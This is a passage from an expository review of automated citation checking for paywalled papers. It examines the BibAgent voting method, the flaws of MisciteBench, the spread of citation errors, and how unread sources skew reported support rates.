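GPT-5.4 labelled 33% of the supported claims in SCitance as NEI. At that rate, if the 630 abstracts that aren't silent all support their claims, it would send about 208 of those claims for review unnecessarily. It would also send about 300 of the 370 claims with silent abstracts, which do need further reading. A person or a second program would then have to review about half of all the citations.

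Claude would send at most 120 of the 630 for review. Replacing it with GPT-5.4 would therefore prevent at least 11 cases of false support and add at least 88 needless reviews. That may be worthwhile when a program can open the full text in seconds, but for a paywalled paper, each review could require someone to find a library copy.

Pavlíček and colleagues found a similar problem. Even when the packets included the annotators' evidence, the 27-billion judge returned NEI for 59 of 105 supported claims. It recognised only 44 of them as supported, while the smaller model recognised 72. One claim named two men who were jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The passage described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men, so the larger model returned NEI, while the smaller one accepted the claim. Pavlíček and colleagues also cite research on question answering in which larger models were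 less cautious.

The two models differed mainly in how readily they gave a verdict, with or without the evidence. A good verifier gives a verdict when the evidence is present and declines when it is missing. Deng and colleagues tried to teach this by training models on each claim twice, once with the evidence and the correct verdict, and once without the evidence and with NEI as the answer. The resulting models depended more on the evidence than conventionally trained ones and were no less accurate.

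## Judging a paywalled paper by what later papers say about it

A verifier that declines to judge a paper it can't read avoids unfounded verdicts but leaves the citation unchecked. But other researchers may have read the paper and described it in later papers that are free to read. If ten later papers describe a paywalled trial as a study of blood pressure, a citation that presents it as a study of asthma is probably wrong.

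*BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a program built on this idea. The program reads the cited paper when it can get the full text, and otherwise judges the claim by what later papers say about that paper.

### How BibAgent turns citations into a vote

For a paywalled source, the program works in six steps:

1. A language model reduces the citation sentence to a single claim about the source. It keeps numbers and qualifiers such as "may", and it replaces phrases like "this method" with the method's name.
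2. The program looks up later papers that cite the source, mainly in OpenAlex. It keeps those that have a free full text and mention the source in the body as well as in the reference list.
3. It turns each of those mentions into a claim about the source, in the same way as in step 1.
4. A language model groups these claims by subject, such as a method or a finding, and writes one statement for each group. The statement contains only what the claims in the group have in common.
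5. The program gives each statement a weight that depends on the influence of the papers behind it.
6. It compares each statement with the claim it is checking. The statement's vote is +1 if it supports the claim, −1 if it contradicts it, and 0 if it does neither.

The program calculates a paper's influence as 0.6 times its citation percentile among papers from the same field and year, plus 0.4 times the percentile of its journal or conference. A paper at the 90th percentile for citations, in a journal at the 60th, has an influence of 0.54 + 0.24 = 0.78. The program slightly lowers this score for preprints. It then adds up the influence of the papers behind each statement and scales the sums into weights that total 1.

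The final score, V, is the sum of each vote (v) times its weight (w):

V = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₖwₖ

V ranges from −1 to 1. The verdict is "supported" if V is above 0.3, "miscitation" if it is below −0.3, and "undecidable" otherwise. The program also returns "undecidable" if it finds fewer than six open papers that cite the source.

Suppose the claim is that pressure fell by 8 mmHg among all randomised patients in the invented trial, and the citing papers contain three relevant statements.

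| Statement from the citing papers | Weight | Vote | Vote × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure fell by 8 mmHg among all randomised patients | 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 |
| Doctors adjusted the dose every two weeks | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| The 8 mmHg result covers only patients who completed treatment | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 |

V is exactly 0.3, which is not above the threshold, so the verdict is "undecidable". But the statement with the most weight is false, and a small shift in the weights can push V over the threshold. With weights of 0.55, 0.3 and 0.15, V would be 0.4, and only the program's other safeguards would prevent a false finding of support.

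Statements about other subjects add 0 to a claim's score, but their weight still counts toward the total. If statements about dosing carry only a tenth of the weight, a claim about dosing can't score above 0.1, even if every paper that mentions dosing agrees with it. The method can therefore confirm only the things a paper is mostly cited for.

The program's other safeguards make it abstain when the votes are too divided or when a confidence score falls below 0.5. The score is the absolute value of V multiplied by several factors that never exceed 1, so a V of 0.4 always leads to "undecidable". One factor in the published formula, the effective number of statements divided by six, looks like a mistake. The effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, so weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give about 2.6, which caps the confidence at 0.44. The program would then abstain even if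 all three statements supported the claim. But Li and colleagues report average confidence above 0.8 for well-cited sources, so the program they ran probably counts papers instead of statements in this factor.

### A benchmark of constructed errors

To test the program, Li and colleagues built MisciteBench, a set of 6,350 false citation sentences about 254 papers. Each paper comes from a different subject category in a standard index of journals. In each category, they chose the most-cited research article from 2024 or 2025 in the journal with the highest impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles.

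Gemini 2.5 Pro read each paper and wrote 25 false citations of it, five for each of these types of error:

- crediting the work to the wrong author, or giving a reference that nobody can trace;
- relying on an unsuitable source, such as a retracted paper;
- misrepresenting what the paper says;
- applying a result to people or settings that the study didn't cover;
- overstating the evidence, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause.

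In each group of five, three are surface errors, which a single passage of the paper can refute. The other two are deep errors that depend on limitations or details scattered through the text. A second model and three or four specialists checked every sentence, and Li and colleagues kept only those that all the specialists accepted.

They also tried to exclude papers whose contents models could already recall. For each candidate, they wrote ten questions about details found only in the full text and put them to 20 models, giving the models just the title, authors, journal and year. They rejected the paper if any model answered even one question correctly. This is a strict test of recall for details, but a model that answered none correctly could still recall the paper's main finding. They also told the models to answer "unknown" unless they were certain, so the test would have missed vague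 recall.

### What a score of 80.3 means

For the paywall test, Li and colleagues withheld the source papers. GPT-5 scored 36.2 out of 100 when it could search the web and 80.3 when it used BibAgent's voting method. The other 19 models improved too. The lowest score with the voting method was 54.2, well above the best score with web search.

Each model had three attempts at every citation and needed only one success. An attempt succeeded if it gave the right verdict and an explanation that a grading model considered equivalent to the reference explanation. If all the citations were equally hard, GPT-5 would need to succeed in only about 42% of single attempts to score 80.3. If it always succeeded on some citations and always failed on the others, its success rate on single attempts would also be 80.3%. Someone who runs the program once should expect a result between these two figures.

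Part of BibAgent's advantage over web search probably has little to do with voting. BibAgent gave its model passages from papers that cite the source, while the competing model had to find its own evidence. A fairer comparison would give GPT-5 the same passages and ask for a verdict. The published comparison also leaves out an ordinary abstract-only check, so we don't know whether voting works better than reading the abstract.

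The paywall test also left out the deep errors, which make up 2,540 of the 6,350. Li and colleagues reasonably argue that these can't be settled without the source, but deep errors include the kind of missing caveat that makes the 8 mmHg claim false. If GPT-5 had caught none of them, it would have scored about 48 on the whole benchmark. With access to the source papers and using BibAgent's method for readable papers, it scored 98.8 on the same benchmark.

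A more serious problem is that the test contains no correct citations. Its 3,810 sentences cover every combination of 254 papers, five types of error and three surface errors. A program that called every citation wrong would get every verdict right, though it would still have to explain the errors. The score therefore doesn't measure how often a program rejects correct citations.

How often the tool flags sound citations could decide whether a journal editor can use it. Suppose a set of 1,000 citations contains 170 errors, roughly the average rate in medicine, and the tool catches 136 of them. If it also flags 2% of the 830 sound citations, the editor gets about 17 false alarms. At 20%, the editor gets 166, which is more than the errors caught.

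Li and colleagues could get a first estimate of the program's false alarm rate by running it on correct sentences they already have. Gemini wrote a correct version of every false sentence, and the specialists checked those versions too.

### Papers with too few citing papers

The minimum of six papers comes from a separate experiment with 62 sources. For each source, at least 25 papers agreed closely enough to support the statement relevant to the claim. Li and colleagues repeated the vote with smaller samples of those papers. With one or two papers, the program often abstained and was less accurate when it gave a verdict. With six or more, it usually gave a verdict, its accuracy was high and stable, and extra papers added little.

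But this experiment counted the papers behind one statement, while the rule counts all the open papers that cite the source. Six citing papers could easily split into three statements with two papers each, and the program did poorly with so few. Six of the many papers that cite a famous article may also describe it better than the only six that cite an obscure one.

The sources in MisciteBench are among the most cited recent papers in their fields, so the benchmark is weak evidence about less cited papers. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* mapped the research on swimming pools and childhood asthma and found that the median article had been cited by four other papers in the set. That count leaves out citations from other fields, but BibAgent can only use citing papers that are free to read. If half of them are, a source needs about 12 citing papers to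 reach BibAgent's minimum, and a paper published last month won't have any yet.

Papers that question a popular belief may be especially hard to check. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the belief that β-amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, damages muscle in a disease called inclusion body myositis. Ten papers had original data on whether the protein was in the muscle. The four that supported the belief received 94% of the 214 citations to these papers, while the six that weakened or refuted it received about two citations each. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar pattern in research on surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. A network of 72 studies contained only two citations of a paper that questioned whether the operation works.

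### When citing papers repeat one another's mistakes

Going with what most later papers say about a source corrects errors only if the papers make their errors independently. Suppose each of six papers has a 17% chance of misreporting the source. If their errors are independent, the chance that four or more are wrong is less than 1%, and those that are wrong would rarely make the same mistake. If five of the papers copied their description from the sixth, the chance that all six are wrong is 17%, the same as for one paper.

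Researchers seem to copy one another's descriptions of sources. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) used an automated measure to compare 13 million pairs of sentences, one from a citing paper and one from its source. When a paper described a source inaccurately, later papers that cited both described the source even less accurately. The study calls this the "telephone effect", after the children's game.

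Greenberg shows how widely one such mistake can spread. One of the neglected papers found neither β-amyloid nor the protein it comes from in the muscle of three out of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the belief. Within ten years, 7,848 chains of supporting citations ran through those three papers.

BibAgent would probably have abstained in this case, because three papers is below its minimum of six and the later papers in the chains mostly didn't cite the original. But the three papers shared two authors, and BibAgent would have counted them as three separate votes. The six-paper minimum is weak protection against this, because one research group could write all six. In the whole network, 95% of the citation chains passed through four reviews by a single group.

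The minimum doesn't protect against a mistake that hundreds of papers repeat. In 1980, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a five-sentence letter about addiction among 39,946 inpatients. About a third of them had received opioids, according to Becker and Fiellin (2017), and *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective* reports that four became addicted. The letter did not cover people who take opioids at home for months or years.

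By 2017, 608 publications had cited the letter. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* summarises an analysis which found that 72% of them used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 81% didn't mention that the letter's patients were in hospital.

BibAgent's design would probably make this worse. Each statement contains only what the papers behind it have in common, so the detail that the patients were hospitalized, which 81% of the papers leave out, is likely to disappear. Suppose the letter is then cited for the claim that addiction is rare in patients with chronic pain. If votes were weighted by number of papers, with +1 from the 72% and 0 from the rest, V would be 0.72, far above the threshold. The program would still abstain, because its confidence check counts neutral votes as disagreement. But if +1 votes made up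 90% of the weight, the program would probably wrongly report that the letter supports the claim, an error that anyone who opened the letter could spot in seconds from the word "hospitalized".

Corrections don't help much either. CBS News reported that the journal published an editor's note about the letter in 2017, but a tally of what later papers say about the letter would still count the papers published before the note.

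The same thing happens outside medicine. Thousands of documents state that irrigated farms produce 40% of the world's crops and take 70% of the fresh water that people withdraw. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) traced the citations for these figures through 3,693 documents. Between 60% and 80% of the citation chains ended at a document that had no data for the figure or didn't mention it. At least six documents cite a 2014 United Nations report for the 40% figure, but the report doesn't contain it.

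Six is BibAgent's minimum. If those six were the only open papers citing the report, and all were equally clear, BibAgent would count a unanimous vote for a number that the report doesn't contain. In practice, other papers cite the report for other things, and their neutral votes might keep V below 0.3. Puy and colleagues also found that about one chain in seven changed the strength of the claim, for example by turning "up to 40%" into "40%". A vote among the later papers would favour the most common wording.

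Weighting by influence doesn't solve this, since a highly cited paper can describe its sources badly. *Selective citation in scientific literature* examined research on the health effects of bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics. Papers that reported harm were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as those that didn't, and papers by well-known authors or in high-impact journals also tended to be cited more. BibAgent would give such papers more weight for reasons that have little to do with how carefully their authors read the source. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reproduce shared misconceptions and favour prestigious journals, and they recommend that a person review any verdict with serious consequences.

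### What citation sentences add to an abstract

Even if a vote is unreliable, the sentences behind it can contain useful information. Divoli and colleagues, whose small hand-checked sample appeared earlier, also automatically compared 104 molecular biology papers with 11,199 sentences citing them. Together, the citing sentences covered most of the biological concepts in the abstracts (75–80% in most categories) and added about 20% more.

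Many of the additions were experimental methods, as in the hand-checked sample, so a later paper might mention the invented trial's dosing schedule when the abstract doesn't. New concepts kept appearing for years after publication, so the method should work better for older papers.

The papers studied had more than 100 citation sentences each on average, far more than most papers ever get, so a verifier will usually have fewer to work with. Much of the extra information also came from sentences that cite several papers. If a sentence mentions a dosing schedule and cites three trials, a verifier can't tell which trial used it. Sentences that cite only one paper avoid this problem, but they added much less information, and the researchers couldn't find a few of the added concepts anywhere in the cited paper.

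These figures also count concepts rather than claims, and "dizziness was common on the drug" and "dizziness was rare on the drug" contain the same concepts. Citation sentences are therefore better for showing where to look than for establishing what the source reports. If several papers mention a dosing schedule, it is probably worth asking a library for the source's full text.

### Preprints, trial registrations and reviews

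Before using a substitute, a verifier should make sure that it can't get the paper. Mocan and colleagues tested their tool on 992 references, and it failed to find a free copy for 421. When they checked those again, 231 had no free copy anywhere and 77 lacked an identifier, but the tool had missed free copies of the other 113, more than a quarter of the 421. About 7% of the PDFs that the tool did download were not the cited paper.

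For truly closed papers, other documents may be more useful than passing citations. The table shows what each could contribute for the invented trial.

| Substitute | What it could settle | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Almost any claim, including those about dosing and dizziness | The authors may have changed the results before publication |
| Trial registration | The planned primary outcome and treatment, and sometimes the results and side effects | The trial may not have followed the plan |
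| Systematic review | The results that the reviewers extracted, perhaps including the 4 mmHg figure | It covers only the outcomes the reviewers cared about |
| Later papers that cite the trial | The main finding, and sometimes a method | They may repeat one another's mistakes |

A preprint is usually the best of these because it is an earlier version of the same paper. If it describes a dosing schedule, the published paper probably does too. It is weaker evidence for exact numbers, which can change in peer review, and weaker still for the claim that the published paper lacks something. BibAgent accepts a free version as a stand-in only after comparing its title, authors and abstract with those of the cited paper, along with the reference lists when available. This check should catch a different paper with a similar title, but it probably won't reveal that a single number was corrected before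 publication.

A trial registration is a public record that researchers create, ideally before they enrol the first patient. It can reveal a changed primary outcome. Some registries, including the American ClinicalTrials.gov, also publish results for many trials and list the number of participants in each analysis. For the invented trial, an entry listing 290 participants for the 8 mmHg result would show that the claim about all 400 patients is false. But a registration shows what the researchers did or planned, and the paper may report it differently. Registrations also exist mainly for clinical trials, so they don't help with papers in chemistry or history.

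Systematic reviews come closest to an independent reading of the source. Reviewers normally read the full papers and record the results in tables, often with a second person checking. This is very different from a review that mentions a trial in one sentence, like those that spread the β-amyloid belief. BibAgent doesn't distinguish between them and weights both by citations and journal. A simple improvement would be to give more weight to papers whose authors extracted data from the source, although this would help mostly in medicine, where systematic reviews are common.

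Another option is to leave the citation unjudged and record why. Naboulsi reports that a model checking whether 6,852 citations were real labelled 2.74% of them unverifiable, and that in about a quarter of those cases it recorded that a website had refused access.

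## How unread sources distort reported support rates

A reported support rate can change by more than 20 percentage points depending on how citations that nobody could judge are counted. "90% of citations supported" might mean 90% of all citations or 90% of those the program could read. Citation accuracies on DRBench, a benchmark for AI research tools, range from 78% to 94%, but *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that these figures assume the cited pages can be retrieved.

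Suppose a verifier checks 200 citations, with these invented results:

| What the verifier read | Citations | Supported | Not supported | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 110 | 99 | 11 | 0 |
| Abstract | 70 | 42 | 3 | 25 |
| Nothing | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The verifier found support for 141 citations and left 45 unresolved, 25 because the abstract didn't settle the claim and 20 because there was no text to read. The reported support rate depends on how those 45 are counted.

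| Treatment of the 45 unresolved citations | Calculation | Support rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 141 of 155 | 91% |
| Count them as failures | 141 of 200 | 70.5% |
| Count them as successes | 186 of 200 | 93% |

A fourth option is to report three separate figures: 70.5% supported, 7% not supported and 22.5% unresolved. This requires no assumption about the unread sources.

All of these figures accept the verdicts based on abstracts. A stricter reader might trust only the 110 full-text verdicts, since an abstract can seem to support a claim that the paper contradicts. The other 90 citations would then be undecided, and the true support rate could be anywhere from 49.5% (99 of 200) to 94.5% (189 of 200). The upper end rises because the three contradictions found in abstracts might also be wrong verdicts.

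### Why dropping them isn't neutral

Dropping the unresolved citations gives the same result as assuming that 91% of them are supported, like the rest, which is why 91% is close to the most optimistic figure.

The assumption is probably too generous for the 25 undecided abstracts. If a paper never mentions the claim, the verifier usually can't decide from its abstract, so bad citations tend to end up in this group. Suppose 10% of the 70 citations checked against abstracts are bad, the same share as among the full texts. Then seven are bad, and the verifier caught three of them. If its 42 "supported" verdicts are right, the other four are among the 25, and only 84% of that group is supported.

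Naboulsi used a program to check whether citations were real, then ran 500 of them through it again, half from an early part of the original run and half from a later part. Of the early citations first labeled unverifiable, 31 got a definite verdict the second time, and 29 of those verdicts were "fabricated". Among early citations that had a definite verdict from the start, only about 41% of the definite second verdicts were "fabricated". In the later half, the share was about 50% in both groups. Dropping the unverifiable citations could therefore have been badly misleading for the early half and harmless for the later half. The program had also become more likely to return "fabricated" during the original run, which may explain part of the early result.

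Survey researchers have the same problem with households that never answer, because some addresses may be empty. In *Estimating the Eligibility Status of Cases with Unknown Eligibility*, Amaya, Marlar and English (2025) describe response rates that count all, some or none of the unknown cases as eligible. A common method assumes that the unknown cases resemble the known ones. But the US postal service returns most mail sent to empty homes, so the addresses that stay unknown are more likely than average to be occupied. Amaya and colleagues tell researchers to justify and document their choice, and never to pick a figure because it raises the response rate. The same rule would suit decisions about how to count unread sources in citation checks.

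### Why more citations don't narrow the range

Checking 20,000 citations instead of 200 would shrink the margin of sampling error on the 91% from about 4.5 points either way to less than half a point. But if the same share stayed unresolved, the range from 70.5% to 93% wouldn't narrow.

That range is 22.5 points wide, which equals the unresolved share (45 of 200). *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives the general rule, which goes back to the economist Charles Manski, that with no assumptions about the missing cases, the range is as wide as the missing share. Sampling more cases adds information about the observable ones but none about the others. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) also separates this problem from ordinary sampling error, which usually shrinks as the sample grows. A very large audit can therefore be more misleading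 than a small one, because a figure like "91%, give or take half a point" looks conclusive.

Reading some of the missing sources reduces the uncertainty. Suppose someone picks 15 of the 45 unresolved citations at random, gets the papers through a library and finds that 12 of the citations are supported. The best estimate of the support rate for all 200 citations is then 88.5%, with a range of roughly 83% to 91%. Reading those 15 papers reduces the uncertainty more than adding thousands of citations to the original 200 would. The sample has to be random because the 15 easiest papers to get may not resemble the other 30.

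Recording why each source is missing can also help a little. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies this idea to a study of HIV in Malawi, where some test results were missing because of careless data collection unrelated to anyone's HIV status. In the invented audit, suppose 8 of the 20 unreadable sources are missing only because the verifier's internet connection failed at random moments. Dropping those eight is reasonable and narrows the range to between 73% and 93%. The same reasoning doesn't apply to papers missing because a publisher blocks automated downloads, since they all come from that publisher's journals.

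### The denominator in MagTrace

Sun and Peng (2026), in *MagTrace*, present a program that searches the literature for a material's magnetic order, which is the pattern of directions in which its atoms' magnetic moments point, repeated through the crystal. They compared three ways of finding this order with the same model, Claude Sonnet 5. The model answered from memory, answered using the abstracts from a single search, or ran as the full agent, which searched four databases repeatedly and read free full texts. Each condition produced 108 answers, six for each of 18 materials.

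A smaller model then compared each claim with the abstract of the paper cited for it. The abstract contradicted the claim for 21 of 122 citations from memory (17%), 65 of 1,274 from the single search (5%) and 36 of 550 from the full agent (7%). These percentages cover only citations with a readable abstract. With other denominators, the same contradictions give a different ranking:

| Contradicted citations | From memory | Single search | Full agent |
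|---|---|---|---|
| Per 100 citations with a readable abstract | 17 | 5 | 7 |
| Per 100 magnetic orders reported | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Per 100 answers | 19 | 60 | 33 |

Citing from memory looks worst in the first row and best in the other two, mainly because the model cited far fewer readable papers that way. The first row is the right one for judging how far to trust a citation. The last row is closer to the number of bad citations a reader has to remove from an answer, but a program can improve its result there by citing less or by citing papers that nobody can check.

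Many of the papers cited from memory had no abstract to read. Another 42 citations gave only a title that resembled a paper in the databases without clearly matching it, and Sun and Peng left those out. Adding these 42 back would put the contradiction rate for citations from memory between 13%, if none were contradicted, and 38%, if all were. Including the papers without abstracts would widen this range further.

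The ranking in the first row is probably still right, but the size of the gap is much less certain. The contradiction rate from memory would fall to the full agent's only if the model had about 200 unread citations with no contradictions among them, which is hard to believe when one in six of the readable ones is contradicted.

The 17% also leaves out papers cited from memory that don't exist, because they have no abstract to contradict the claim. For 25% of the magnetic orders from memory with at least one citation that could be looked up, none of the cited titles led to a paper. The figures were 2% for the single search and 0% for the full agent.

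Sun and Peng also give each condition a citation score. A citation with a working DOI gets 1 point, or 0.8 if the abstract doesn't address the claim. If there is no abstract, the citation still gets the full point. So an unread paper is left out of the contradiction rate but counts as a success in the citation score, where it can get more points than a paper whose abstract was checked.

The small difference between the single search and the full agent could be due to chance. It may also come from the check, since the single search drew its claims from abstracts and often kept them vague. For 85% of the magnetic orders it reported, it left out how the pattern repeats, compared with 50% for the full agent. Sun and Peng used abstracts for every citation so that the check would be equally strict for free and paywalled papers, but this puts a program that reads full texts at a disadvantage.

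The judging model was also wrong on 8 of 31 hard cases that the researchers labelled by hand, most often because it accepted a specific claim when the abstract was more general. The 17% may not apply to newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.81 overall from memory in the same test, compared with 0.55 for Sonnet 5.

### When an audit includes only open-access papers

An audit can avoid unread sources by including only citations to papers that are free to read. Sarol and colleagues did this when they checked citations to the 100 most cited articles in an open-access collection. This leaves almost no citations unresolved, but the result describes only citations to free papers, in this case highly cited ones.

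Free papers differ from the rest in some known ways. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* states that the part of PubMed Central open to text mining is a biased sample of biomedicine. It leaves out some journals, and most of it dates from the past 5 to 10 years, while PubMed has many articles from decades earlier. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification*, a review of diabetes research limited to open-access papers, argues that the results it reports are probably too optimistic, because publication fees favour well-funded institutions, which also tend to have larger and better datasets. The review adds that the size of this bias can't be determined from its own records.

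The few direct comparisons of open and closed papers have found small differences. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested a program that selects papers for reviews and extracts their data. The researchers ran it first on open-access papers, then on 1,004 closed ones about Ebola, Lassa, Zika and the first SARS virus, which they obtained through a university. Results were broadly similar. The largest gap was in using the full text to select papers for a review, where the program did slightly better on closed papers (macro-F1 of 0.918) than on open ones (0.860).

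*Systematic review and pooled analysis of randomized controlled trials*, which covers 406 trials from the Gulf states, found no significant link between open access and trial quality. For example, among trials from 2006 to 2018, 56% of those published open access and 57% of the others had a low risk of bias in how they randomised patients.

This is mildly reassuring, but neither comparison measured whether authors describe paywalled papers less accurately than open ones. That seems plausible, because an author without a subscription may have read only the abstract. Until someone checks a random sample of citations to paywalled papers against the full texts, a support rate from open papers shouldn't be treated as the rate for the whole literature.

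Dropping unread sources also complicates comparisons between human and AI authors. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that 77–92% of the real papers cited by ten language models were open access, compared with roughly half of the literature. A verifier could therefore read more of the sources in an AI-written text than in a typical human one, and dropping the rest would affect the two support rates differently. The share of sources a verifier can read also depends on the topic. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) reports that when AI research agents looked for papers from before 2005 on a heart-muscle protein, 37% of the real papers they cited were closed access.

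### What a report has to include

A reader can interpret a support rate only if the report also gives:

- the total number of citations, and how the researchers chose them, including whether they left out paywalled papers;
- the number read at each access level, with the verdicts for each level;
- the number unresolved, and why, with paywalls, failed downloads and undecided abstracts counted separately;
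- the rates with all unresolved citations counted first as failures and then as successes;
- how often the verifier agrees with people who have read the full papers.

The first table in the invented example covers most of this in three rows. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026), a study of academic ebook collections, shows that the habit is practical. It classifies every source as read in full, read only as an abstract, or known only through another source, and it doesn't use sources in the last group as evidence.

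The report also has to name the unit it counts, because the same set of flagged citations can correctly be reported as several different figures. Sarol and colleagues' program flagged 34% of citations as wrong. Those citations appeared in 37% of the citing articles and affected 98 of the 100 cited articles.

How missing sources are counted hardly matters when very few are missing. In Jeong's audit, so few citations lacked a record that the 15.9% rate of unsupported claims would only change to 15.8% if they were all counted as supported, or 16.5% if they were all counted as unsupported. But a reader who trusts only full texts would still consider nearly all of the audit's verdicts open.
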